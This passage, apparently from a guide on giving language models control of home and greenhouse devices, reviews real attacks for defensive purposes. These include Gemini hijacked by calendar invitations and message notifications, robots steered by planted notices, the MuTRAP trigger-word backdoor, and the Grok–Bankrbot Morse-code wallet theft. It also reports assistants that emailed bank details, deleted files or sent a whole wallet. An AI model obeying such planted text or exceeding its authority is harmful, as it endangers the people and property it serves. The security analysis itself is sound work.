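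When device use was discouraged, the language model used the devices much less without losing much accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the other two methods. According to the main text, model predictive control performed about as well as before and reinforcement learning became noticeably less accurate. According to a figure caption, however, model predictive control struggled to follow the target and reinforcement learning followed it closely.

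The language model's clearest advantage was that it took less work to set up. Model predictive control needed an accurate model of the box and knowledge of numerical optimisation, and reinforcement learning needed long training and a carefully designed reward. GPT-4o needed neither training nor much specialist knowledge. The versions that used a prediction model saved less work, because someone had to build that model first.

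The comparison also favours the language model because the researchers plotted its best version, which they could identify only after the tests. A grower choosing a version in advance might have picked a worse one. The experiments measured how well each controller followed a target on working equipment, so they give no evidence about how any of them would handle a stuck sensor or a lost connection.

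### What the cyber agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI, including language models, in industrial plants. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine government agencies in seven countries issued the guidance jointly, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. It is voluntary and meant for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks and power stations.

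The agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard diagram of an industrial site with sensors and actuators at the bottom, local controllers and supervisory systems above them, and business networks at the top. They write that predictive machine-learning models typically work in the operational layers and language models in the business layers, "potentially on data exported from the OT [operational technology] network". This describes common practice and does not forbid anything. In the terms used here, it is closest to reporting or proposing, because the model analyses a copy of the data and a person decides what to change in the plant. The agencies also recommend sending data out to the AI system so that the system has no permanent connection into the plant.

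They are firmer about safety, by which they mean physical safety in systems that can harm people or property. They write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI can be unreliable and can fabricate plausible information. A language model could therefore summarise a waterworks' maintenance records, but it should not decide whether the water is safe to release.

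The advice on control in general is less strict. The agencies tell operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and delays. "Limit" still allows some direct control. They also urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A model that sets targets also influences control, so in a plant a person would normally approve its changes.

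The agencies also tell operators to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before adding AI. The hobbyist's radiator would not need AI, since a thermostat can control it.

The reasons behind the advice for critical infrastructure also apply to a home greenhouse, even though a ruined tomato crop is not a public emergency. A model that runs every 30 minutes may respond too late to a hard frost, and an invented reading misleads a gardener as easily as a plant operator.

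### The case for direct control

One argument for more direct control is flexibility, because a model can interpret vague requests that a thermostat cannot. In one *SMH-Bench* request, a user complains that the dining room "feels like a steamer", and the model has to choose a suitable cooling action or ask a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 92% of such requests.

A model can also help find faults. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez point out that when something fails in Home Assistant, users have to click through device histories and decipher error logs, and that people without technical skills may give up on the system. The researchers used a language model to help write 50 test cases, covering problems such as power cuts, conflicting sensors and half-finished automations. Agents that observed the result of each action before taking the next were hardly worth their extra cost for ordinary control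 of several devices, but showed promise in responding to failures.

The third argument is that there may be no expert on site. Few gardeners can build a predictive controller, and the owner may be asleep when a fan stops at 3 a.m. A model that can act might restart the fan, as Claude restarted the tomato's equipment, instead of only sending the owner a message.

These are good reasons to use a model, but most of them do not require letting it switch devices directly. A model can interpret a vague complaint and respond by lowering the thermostat's target, and it can diagnose a fault from logs without permission to change anything. Direct control has the clearest advantage when a repair is urgent and nobody is available to make it. Even then, the model has to be running, and Claude could do nothing for the tomato during the shutdown.

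Giving a model the ability to repair things also increases the damage it could do. Home Assistant's interface for language models excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose a broader interface so that their agents could manage integrations and automations as well as devices. An agent that can use this broader interface to restart a failed automation may also be able to disable a working one.

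In the invented greenhouse, how much control the model should get depends on the device. It can keep direct control of the pump, provided each command includes a duration and something outside the model limits the total. Running the pump for a minute by mistake wastes ten litres, and the plants can survive a missed watering.

The model's control of the heater should be reduced to setting a target temperature. It can choose a warmer night after reading the forecast, while a thermostat responds to the temperature between the model's wake-ups. The same thermostat can work the vent, so the model needs no command to open or close it and can't leave it open in a frost through a mistaken call. The thermostat could still close the vent on someone's hand, just as the model could.

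## How planted text makes a model operate a device

After deciding how much control the model gets, the builder works out who can influence it by listing every source the model reads and who can write to each one. The list should include images and sound, because many models now accept both.

The model in the greenhouse example has only a few sources of input so far. Suppose the owner also connects it to a calendar, an email account, a phone, a camera and a microphone, so that it can plan around holidays and answer spoken questions.

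| What the model reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The builder |
| Tool descriptions | The builder, or whoever runs the MCP server |
| Device names | Anyone whose account on the home platform can rename a device |
| Sensor readings | Anyone who can reach the sensor or its connection |
| Web pages, such as a weather forecast | The site's operator, and anyone who can post there |
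| Calendar event titles | Anyone with the owner's email address, depending on the settings |
| Email subjects and messages | Anyone with the owner's email address |
| Names and contents of shared files | Anyone who can share a file with the owner |
| Phone notifications | Anyone who can send the owner a message |
| Posts that mention the greenhouse | Anyone on the network |
| Camera images | Anyone who can put a sign or a screen in view |
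| Speech | Anyone within earshot, including people on television |
| The model's own saved notes | The model, and so anyone whose text it has read |

Only the text in the first row is certain to come from the builder. Names and titles are easy to overlook because people think of them as labels, but a model reads them like any other text. The last row matters because text a stranger plants today can stay in the model's notes and affect a run next week.

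Whether planted text gets in can depend on settings the owner may never have looked at. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default. They point out that the known-senders setting does not block invitations from a spouse, a colleague or a former friend, who may have the strongest motive to attack.

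### The calendar invitation

In the best-documented attack of this kind, Nassi and colleagues sent a meeting invitation with planted text in its title. They ran the attack on their own Google accounts, with working devices in a flat in Tel Aviv. The text was in plain English and written to look like a request from the user. It contained instructions for Gemini to wait until the user next typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then operate a device.

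The invitation had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then fetched the event titles, including the planted one, and listed the events, but did not operate any device. When the user thanked it, Gemini switched on the boiler. With other invitations, Gemini responded to thanks by turning on the lights or opening the windows.

The delay got the attack past one of Google's barriers. It also hid the cause, since a person who says "thanks" and hears the boiler start has little reason to suspect a meeting invitation. Before Nassi and colleagues used the delay, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated it against Gemini in February 2024 and again a year later, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025).

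Nassi and colleagues write that Gemini opened the flat's windows, which is why their ratings include a burglary risk. Wired instead describes smart shutters rolling up over four windows. The difference affects how serious the attack was, because if only the shutters moved, a burglar could have seen into the flat but not climbed in.

Google disputed how easy the attack would be. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations. The researchers replied that they had carried out some of their 14 attacks through email subjects or document titles instead of invitations. They published a video of each demonstration but did not report how many attempts each one took, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the paper.

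### Why separating the agents did not stop it

Google had already divided the assistant into several agents. A main model, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the work and passes tasks to smaller agents for the calendar, email, files and home devices. Two rules limit what a hijacked agent can do. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, so the calendar agent cannot call the home agent. Each agent also returns only its output, not its working text.

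Neither rule stopped the planted title, because it was part of the output. The user had asked for the events, so the calendar agent correctly returned their names. The orchestrator, the only model allowed to start the home agent, then added the names to the conversation, including the stranger's text. When the user said "thanks", the orchestrator processed that reply together with the earlier text and started the home agent itself, which the rules allowed.

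Separating agents therefore protects a device only if the stranger's words cannot pass from one agent to the next. A calendar agent that could not repeat event titles would be safe but useless. The greenhouse builder might use one model to summarise posts and another to run the pump. If a summary quotes a post, the second model is also reading untrusted text, and the builder should mark its input as untrusted.

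This also weakens part of the defence that Nassi and colleagues recommend. They describe context isolation as agents sharing only their output with the orchestrator, but their attack had already defeated that arrangement. Their advice on chains of actions likewise repeats Google's rule that agents must not start one another, though it adds a confirmation step when one agent uses several tools in a row. Their safeguard of asking the user before acting on outside data is better suited to this attack.

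### Google's response and what later tests found

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences and met the researchers by video on 6 March. On 26 June it asked them to include its reply in their paper. They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in early August, and by then Google had fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

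In its reply, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had run them on the assistants the public was using. Google also credited the researchers with helping it find and stop a new kind of attack. It extended user confirmations to more actions, including device control, made the assistant stricter about suspicious links, and added classifiers, programs that look for planted instructions in the material Gemini reads. Nassi and colleagues note that Google's published defences either were not in place during their tests or did not work.

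Within days of the conference, on 17 August 2025, the security firm SafeBreach, where Yair works, told Google that a new attack could reach home devices through message notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how planted text in SMS messages, or in messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, reaches Gemini when the user asks it to read out new messages. The old delayed instruction now failed on every attempt, so Google's fix worked against the attack it was designed for. But a different method got past the new defences and could again control windows, lights and the boiler.

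The second attack also made Gemini save a false fact in its long-term memory and set up a daily task, which the first had not managed. Deleting the original message would not have removed either. After an attack like this, the greenhouse builder has to check saved notes and schedules as well as the source of the text.

On 14 November 2025, 89 days after SafeBreach reported the method, Google confirmed that an improved classifier blocked it. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reported the same sequence of discovery and repair. This case and the calendar attack described earlier, which another firm found, suggest that each fix blocks a known method but leaves others to be found.

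Google now also describes indirect prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations of them and uses these to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. For urgent cases, it uses fixed rules, such as confirmations and limits on which tools can follow one another, because engineers can change these faster than they can retrain a model. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but does not say how often. The article's only figure, a 75% increase, is for the production of artificial attack data.

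### Robots that read notices

A robot can pick up planted text from its surroundings as well as from a message. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in a simulated kitchen (*When Prompts Control Robots*, 2026). OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini directed up to three robots, whose main job was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. Without an attack, a single robot finished the job in seven of ten runs.

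The researchers planted some of the text in the task description, as if someone had tampered with the robot's list of jobs, and the rest in the robot's observations, as if its camera had read a printed notice on the counter. The attacker's goal was either to break a mug and an egg, which takes two actions, or to put a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order: pick up the knife, open the door, put the knife inside and close the door.

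The table shows the average share of the attacker's steps that a single robot completed, with five runs behind each figure.

| How the text was worded | Mug and egg, via task | Mug and egg, via notice | Knife, via task | Knife, via notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an order from the system | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| As a warning about the kitchen | 60% | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| In the format of robot commands | 60% | 70% | 60% | 5% |

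The longer goal was much harder to force through a notice, which lowered the average share of steps completed from 63% to 15%. Even that figure can overstate the attack's success, because a robot that only picks up the knife scores 25%. An undisguised command also did worse through a notice (20%) than through the task description (50%). The model therefore distinguished somewhat between its task and its surroundings, but a suitable disguise removed that distinction.

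The results clearly differ between the two goals, but the reason is unclear. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the longer goal failed because the part of the system that makes plans does not see the robots' observations. But in three of five runs in their later tests, the planner read a planted notice and added the attacker's steps to the list of jobs.

This difficulty would give the greenhouse little protection, because one long pump call can empty the tank. Switching on the Gemini researchers' boiler also took a single command.

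Stopping a robot was easier than steering it. One planted text told the robot that the fridge was out of order and that it should put the food elsewhere. In nine of ten runs, the robot completed neither its own task nor the attacker's. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a spoken version, in which safety-sounding phrases of one to five tokens in a robot's audio make it halt. Training a model to stop when it hears a warning is sensible, but it lets anyone within earshot stop the machine, which is dangerous if the machine is the greenhouse heater on a frosty night.

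When several robots shared one model, text planted in one robot's observations could affect what another robot did. The model received all the robots' observations together and wrote their actions in a fixed order. When the researchers planted a notice in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's steps in all five runs, although nothing in its own observations mentioned them. When the experiment was repeated, this happened in three of five runs. Text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first, probably because the model had already chosen the first robot's action by the time it read the notice.

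The first robot mostly carried on with its job, making an average of 0.6 attempts at the attacker's steps per run, compared with 2.0 by the second robot. An owner who checked only which robot had broken the mug would blame the wrong one. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with two or three robots, the team also finished putting the food away, so checking only whether the job was done would not have revealed the attack.

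At first, giving each robot its own call to the model stopped this spread completely. The researchers then tried twelve planted texts against this setup, and eleven failed to make the second robot do anything harmful. The twelfth presented the attacker's action as a way to protect the food. It passed through a memory that the robots shared, and in one of five runs the second robot broke the egg after finishing its own job. Separate calls never protected a robot from planted text in its own observations.

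These figures come from a simulation with an old, small model and no safety filters, and most conditions had only five runs. The researchers fed the text straight to the model, whereas a robot reading a notice through a camera would sometimes misread it. They class 35 of the 50 single-robot runs with the mug and egg as achieving the attacker's goal, but the robots completed only 45% of the steps on average. If the robot had broken both objects in all 35 runs, the average would be at least 70%, so the 35 must include runs in which it broke only one.

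### Commands from cameras and microphones

A home assistant that watches and listens all day will pick up many commands not meant for it. For example, a character in a film might say "turn off the lights", or one person might ask another to open a window. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this ambient prompt injection, which requires no attacker, in *PromptShield Home*.

Their test set has only 17 scored video clips, made from scenes that two of the researchers acted out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each clip, a system had to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. The right decision was to do nothing or ask first in 14 clips and to act in the other three, which contained two genuine commands and a real fall.

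| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors, such as a wake word | 14 | 3 |
| One model with video | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| One model with video and a speech transcript | 4 | 0 |
| One model with video and sound | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Three samples from one model, with a vote | 1 | 0 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| Two models and an arbiter | 1 | 1 |

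Zhang and colleagues do not give a single detection rate, but one can be calculated from their counts. The video model with no added description held back all 14 unintended commands, but it also failed to act in all three cases where action was right. Its detection rate and its false alarm rate would therefore both be 100%. The three specialist roles blocked all 17 clips and so scored 82% for accuracy, which was the highest of any system but the same as a switch that was permanently off would score.

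More information did not reliably help. Adding a transcript of the speech increased the number of clips in which the video model acted wrongly from zero or one to four, which the researchers attribute to errors in the transcripts. The model that heard the sound directly usually asked the user what to do, but its decision changed in 16 of the 17 clips when the researchers repeated the test five times. Giving the video model more frames increased the delay from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds and did not recover the missed actions they tracked. At 64 frames or more, the model also wrongly acted on a clip it had previously blocked.

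Every model set-up missed the fall. The researchers judged that simple detectors would have caught it, but did not run any. They suggest using a dedicated sensor to notice a possible fall and a model to filter out false alarms such as yoga poses. Choosing the better of the detectors and the video model for each clip would give 16 right answers out of 17, but nobody has built a system that makes this choice.

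The test provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. Only three clips involved a command from a screen or a television, and seven involved people talking to each other or to themselves. The models were also fairly small and could run on a single processor. The test is more useful for understanding accidental triggers. In a greenhouse with a microphone, a visitor who says "it looks dry in here" could start the pump without anyone intending it, and a model strict enough to ignore the visitor may also ignore the owner.

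### A model with a hidden trigger word

The attacks described so far change what the model reads. An attacker can also tamper with the model before the builder installs it, so that one odd word changes its behaviour. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The builder cannot find it by checking the list of text sources, because the harmful behaviour is already in the model.

Working at Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for robots in *MuTRAP*. Companies often adapt a general model to a robot's job by training a soft prompt, a small block of numbers that accompanies each request. The general model stays unchanged on a central server. The attacker tampers only with the soft prompt, by supplying its training data or gaining access to the training process.

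Training then pursues two aims together:

training error = error on ordinary requests + error on requests with a trigger word

The training data pairs ordinary requests with the correct plan, such as the steps for making coffee, and requests containing a trigger with the attacker's plan. Training on both teaches the soft prompt to guide the model normally unless the trigger appears.

The method worked on all seven models tested. The altered models produced the harmful steps 97.3 to 100% of the time when a request contained a trigger word, and avoided harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't. In a simulated home, five of the altered models completed household tasks slightly more often on average than unaltered ones, so a builder who tested only normal requests would have seen nothing wrong.

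An attacker can also plant many triggers, which makes it harder for defenders to find a single suspicious word. When the researchers optimised 20 triggers before training, even the weakest worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the harmful plan in only 1.6% of cases. When they picked 20 triggers by hand, the weakest worked 84.7% of the time and unrelated words set off the plan in 40.3% of cases, so people might discover a crude backdoor by accident.

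The researchers then put an altered model in charge of a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife, an apple and a toy hand on the table. They asked the robot to serve the apple and added a trigger word. The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and moved to cut the toy hand. The trigger word is "herical" in the paper but "CF" in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and in Popular Science. The attack can use several triggers, so the accounts may describe different runs.

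Gadget quotes team member Adnan Siraj Rakin as saying that an attacker needs to know only the application and the type of model. In the paper, the attacker must also get poisoned data into the training or run the training. Rakin's wider concern is that many robotics companies use models that someone else has trained for them. A greenhouse builder who uses a large supplier's standard model is less exposed to this attack than one who downloads a free "gardening" version from a stranger.

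A trigger can be an object in the camera's view instead of a word. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a compact disc. When it lay near their robot arm, an instruction to put rubbish in a bin became an instruction to put the bin in the rubbish.

A trigger word still has to reach the model, and a public account makes that easy. If the greenhouse ran on an altered model, a stranger could trigger the altered behavior by including the word in a post. A filter for planted instructions would miss it, because a single nonsense word contains no instruction.

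### Checking the plan before the robot moves

The same team also tried to catch harmful plans after the model writes them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The system first filters out objects that the plan does not involve. It then shows the judge one action at a time, along with the earlier actions and the current state of the room. The robot stops if the judge finds an action unsafe. Otherwise, another call to the model predicts how the action would change the room.

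Keeping track of the room helps with plans whose steps each look harmless on their own. Putting a cardboard box in the bin is fine unless the robot put someone's medicine in the box a few steps earlier. To test the system, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as pouring detergent into a glass or switching on a stove with paper on it. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

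The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. It gives the share of harmful plans that each method caught and the share of each method's alarms that were correct.

| Judge | Caught, whole plan | Alarms correct, whole plan | Caught, PROTEA | Alarms correct, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
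| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With PROTEA, these three judges caught about as many harmful plans as when they saw everything at once, but they raised more false alarms. Seeing one action at a time, they objected to a robot walking towards a bin, or to throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. PROTEA did help three other models, which had caught only 51 to 79% of harmful plans without it. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge.

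False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than in the test. Nearly all of a household robot's plans are harmless, so even a judge that rarely flags a harmless plan would raise mostly false alarms. An owner who sees many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms or switch the judge off.

These figures also do not measure how well PROTEA would stop the trigger-word robot, because the researchers inserted the harmful steps into the test plans themselves and did not run PROTEA on plans from their altered models. They also assume that the judge is trustworthy. If a builder used the same altered model to write and check the plan, the judge might have the same backdoor.

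### Staged demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers staged all of these demonstrations, using their own shutters, simulated mugs and a toy hand they provided, and that is a fair objection. Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not used the Gemini flaws, and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google can see far more of Gemini's traffic than anyone outside the company, but it also has a commercial reason to reassure people.

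The objection applies most strongly to the robot studies. An attacker would have to find a robot controlled by a language model, then feed it text or tamper with the model's training. The robot would also have to lack the filters that the simulation left out. The Gemini experiments are stronger evidence because they used a product in public use, working home devices and messages that needed no special equipment. SafeBreach then controlled devices again after Google had strengthened its defences. Together, these experiments show that a stranger's text can make a commercial assistant operate devices in a home.

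It is much less certain how often anyone does this maliciously. Wen's statement was more than a year old by late 2026, and Google Home has opened to outside agents since then. Victims may also not recognise an attack, because the record would show their assistant switching on the boiler just after they spoke to it, which looks like a misunderstanding or a fault. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened.

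Motive probably explains part of the gap between the attacks that are possible and those people have reported. Planted text has helped a thief, who could have been anywhere, take cryptocurrency through a chatbot. Opening a window is useful only to someone who can reach it or who wants to frighten the people living there. The most likely attackers on a home are therefore burglars, former partners and pranksters, who would need only one target.

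The greenhouse would mainly attract pranksters, who could easily reach it through its public account. It also lacks the testers, classifiers and traffic records that Google relies on, so the owner might be the only person able to notice an attack.

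## When a social media post can start an action

In the Gemini attacks, the planted text did nothing until the user asked about upcoming events. In the greenhouse, any post that mentions its account starts the model, even on a frosty night while the owner is asleep.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 87%. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from the results. If the greenhouse's account replies "Watered for 60 seconds!" or a public page shows its tank level, the attacker can see which wording worked and refine it.

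Many posts arriving at once can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose 20 people ask for water in the same minute. The software starts 20 runs of the model, and each run gets the same dry soil reading because no water has reached the sensor yet. Each run orders one minute of water, which is reasonable on its own, but together they give the beds 200 litres, enough for five days. To prevent this, the software has to handle one post at a time and wait for the water to soak in before it takes the next reading.

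The software can identify which account sent a post, but not who posted it or whether that person is authorized to control the pump. A thief exploited a similar weakness in May 2026.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers people who tag its account on the social network X. The cryptocurrency service Bankr has a bot, Bankrbot, that carries out orders people post in plain language, such as sending tokens to someone. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Bankr explained in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

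The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked its full transfer functions. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so nobody there could have refused the token.

On 4 May the attacker tagged Grok in a post containing a message in Morse code. The post has since disappeared, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs what followed from other posts and the transaction record. Grok translated the message into plain English and posted the result as a reply. The reply tagged Bankrbot and contained an instruction for it to send 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token.

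Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the account that controlled the wallet and sent the tokens to the attacker. Nobody had stolen a password or key. Grok had done a routine translation, and its account was authorized to give Bankrbot commands. As in the Gemini attack, a stranger's text reached the component that could act through another component that it trusted.

Bankr had once guarded against this. In March 2025 an X user asked Grok to name a new token, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, the token the thief later took. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that Bankr stopped its bot from responding to Grok after exchanges between the two bots had produced 17 tokens. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said the developers later rewrote the agent and did not carry the block over.

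After the theft, Bankr added a stricter block and pointed owners to other controls. One stops Bankr from acting on X replies for a given account, which would have prevented the theft. Another restricts which internet addresses can use an account's API keys, the passwords that programs use, but it would not have helped because the order arrived as a public reply.

Reports put the loss between $150,000 and $200,000. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists one headline with each figure, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives the range. All the reports describe the same 3 billion tokens, so the estimates differ because of the price used, from 0.005 to 0.0067 cents per token. The price of such a token can change quickly, and the thief soon sold the tokens, which may have lowered it. The best single figure is about $174,000, which BeInCrypto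 gives as the value at the time of the transfer. The security firm SlowMist calculated $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*.

0xDeployer reported that 80% of the money came back, and SlowMist put the share at 80 to 88%, which leaves roughly $21,000 to $35,000 missing. Some accounts describe the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB holders called the case outright theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

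SlowMist blamed Bankr's design more than Grok. It said Bankr turned Grok's words into a transfer without checking who wanted it, and gave a wallet risky powers just because someone had activated a membership.

### What carries over to a pump

The theft involved money, but most of the same method would work on a pump. Suppose the greenhouse accepted watering commands from a chatbot's account. A stranger could ask the chatbot to translate a coded message, and its reply could mention the greenhouse and contain a command to water for an hour. A filter for suspicious commands might miss the coded post, and the greenhouse would receive only a clear sentence from an approved account.

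A paid membership could serve the same purpose as the membership token. If the owner let paying supporters run the pump for longer, a stranger could buy a membership for an account they knew how to manipulate. The builder should therefore check whether outsiders can add to an account's powers, including by giving it something.

The financial motive is weaker here, because nobody can sell water that has soaked into a flower bed. But an audience can create one. Fans of the tomato plant Sol created a cryptocurrency token named after it, and the token's market value reached $1 million, according to Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it*. Posts do not control Sol, but if they did, a trader betting on a fall in the token's price might want the plant to die.

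Recovery also differs, because a thief can return stolen tokens but nobody can revive frozen tomatoes. However, a crypto transfer takes effect almost at once, while the pump needs 100 minutes to empty a full tank, so someone who notices early can save most of the water.

A public request can also cause harm when nobody is trying to deceive the model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which received a stranger's request for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The operator reported this as an error. The payment was about 1,400 times the request. An error of that size in the greenhouse would turn a request for ten litres into 14,000 litres, or fourteen full tanks.

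### Earlier warnings

In September 2022, soon after prompt injection was named, people used public posts to hijack a Twitter bot run by the job site Remoteli.io. The bot was built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and replied automatically to posts that mentioned remote work. Users included new instructions in such posts to make the bot repeat ridiculous and embarrassing phrases, as Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported. The software developer Simon Willison recorded one reply in which the bot promised to "overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

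The bot's replies were public, so every successful attempt showed other users what to copy. According to The Decoder, some users also got the bot to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and write as "we". An attacker who knows a bot's instructions can word the next attempt to fit them. The greenhouse's model could leak its instructions in the same way if it writes public replies.

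Public triggers also caused problems before language models. The service IFTTT ("if this, then that") lets people connect websites and devices with simple rules called recipes. In 2017, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 different recipes that users had published (*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*). They labelled each trigger by who could cause it and each action by who should control it. They counted a recipe as potentially unsafe if its trigger was open to less trusted people than its action. They used a similar test for recipes that could leak private information.

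By these tests, 9,637 recipes (49.9%) were potentially unsafe. In 4,432 of them, outsiders could influence an action. In 3,220, private information could leak, and the other 1,985 had both problems. One published recipe switched a smart plug on and off whenever anyone posted an Instagram photo from a chosen area. If someone posted many photos in quick succession, a lamp on that plug would flash rapidly, which could damage the switch and disturb the people in the house.

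The 49.9% figure overstates the danger, as the researchers acknowledge. It includes recipes that were unsafe only under some settings, and without these the share falls to 37.0%. The most common way for an outsider to influence an action was through a reputable source such as the New York Times, which is unlikely to misuse people's devices deliberately. When the researchers looked closely at a random sample of 200 flagged recipes, a little over a third seemed harmless and about 10% could increase the risk of physical harm. If the sample is typical, about 5% of all the recipes carried a physical risk. A later study, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found significantly fewer realistic risks than the earlier work suggested.

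Surbatovich and colleagues also found that one rule can trigger another by changing the air in a room. If a rule opens a window when the house gets hot, a burglar can cover the air conditioner's outside vent so that the house heats up and the window opens. In the greenhouse, the model no longer has a command for the vent, but the thermostat opens the vent when the air is warmer than the target. A post that got the model to lower the target from 20 to 5 °C could therefore still cause the vent to open.

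### Posts that move real water

Several hobby and art projects have let online audiences control water. In *bailey-x-twitch* (Tubongbanua, 2021), alerts on a Twitch streaming channel activate a pump that waters a houseplant. In *Thirsty Plant*, an LED artwork from NYU ITP, likes on the plant's tweets make water rise through the piece. Neither description mentions a language model, and in each project the audience can trigger only one fixed response.

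The best-known case is data engineer Tyler Wood's zebra plant. Each day a bot posted on the discussion site Reddit, asking whether to water the plant. People voted from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and if most said yes, the software switched on a pump. Britton reports in *The internet decides if and when this plant gets watered* that the first vote had two voters, and that three days later 260 people voted and watering won by 138 to 122.

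Dragovic's *Experiment on Reddit* reports that more than 11,000 people took part over three years. The first plant lived for over two years and died only after Wood moved to another state. Vice's *The Internet Has Spent Three Years Taking Care Of This Guy's Plants* reports that some participants tried to overwater it and that one impersonated Wood to spread false information. The other users organised against the impostor. A language model reading the same thread might have treated the false posts as true, with nobody there to correct it.

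The Telegarden, a robot-tended garden that anyone could plant and water over the internet from 1995 to 2004, also attracted a mostly respectful crowd. A public audience will therefore not necessarily destroy what it controls. But good behaviour by thousands of people protects a plant whose care is decided by a daily vote much better than a pump that obeys every post, because a saboteur has to outvote the others to harm the plant but can misuse the pump alone.

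### A timer that reads strangers' messages

Running the model only on a timer stops strangers from choosing when it runs, but doesn't protect against harmful content in what it reads.

Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes a test of such an arrangement. Journalist Robert Triggs installed the assistant program OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi with fake documents and a throwaway email account. Every five minutes, a timer prompted the model to open one unread email and summarise it. Triggs then emailed the account from an address unknown to the assistant and asked for bank details.

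About a minute later, the assistant emailed back a fake bank statement. The message had not named a file or explained how to send one, so the model searched the documents folder, picked a likely file and worked out how to attach it. In further tests, it deleted the whole folder, supposedly to help hide a birthday surprise, and ran a script from the internet.

That model was a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a home computer. OpenAI's 4o-Mini emailed the bank details and ran commands just as readily. GPT-5-Nano read the documents but asked for confirmation before finishing the tasks, and two of Google's Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation. These were all small or cheap models, and larger ones generally resist better. But a builder who pays for 48 runs a day has a reason to choose a cheap one.

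The request for confirmation worked because the attacker could not answer it by email. If the greenhouse software posted "Shall I run the pump for an hour?" as a public reply, the person who had planted the command could answer yes. The software has to ask the owner through a channel that strangers cannot use, and if the owner is asleep and doesn't reply, it should treat the lack of a reply as a no.

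Triggs also hit Gemini's limit on requests per minute, which cut some tests short. A flood of posts could use up the greenhouse's allowance in the same way. Even if the model refused every stranger's request, it could miss its noon check because the supplier would reject the greenhouse's calls. Timed checks therefore need a separate allowance that posts cannot use.

### Checking who sent the post

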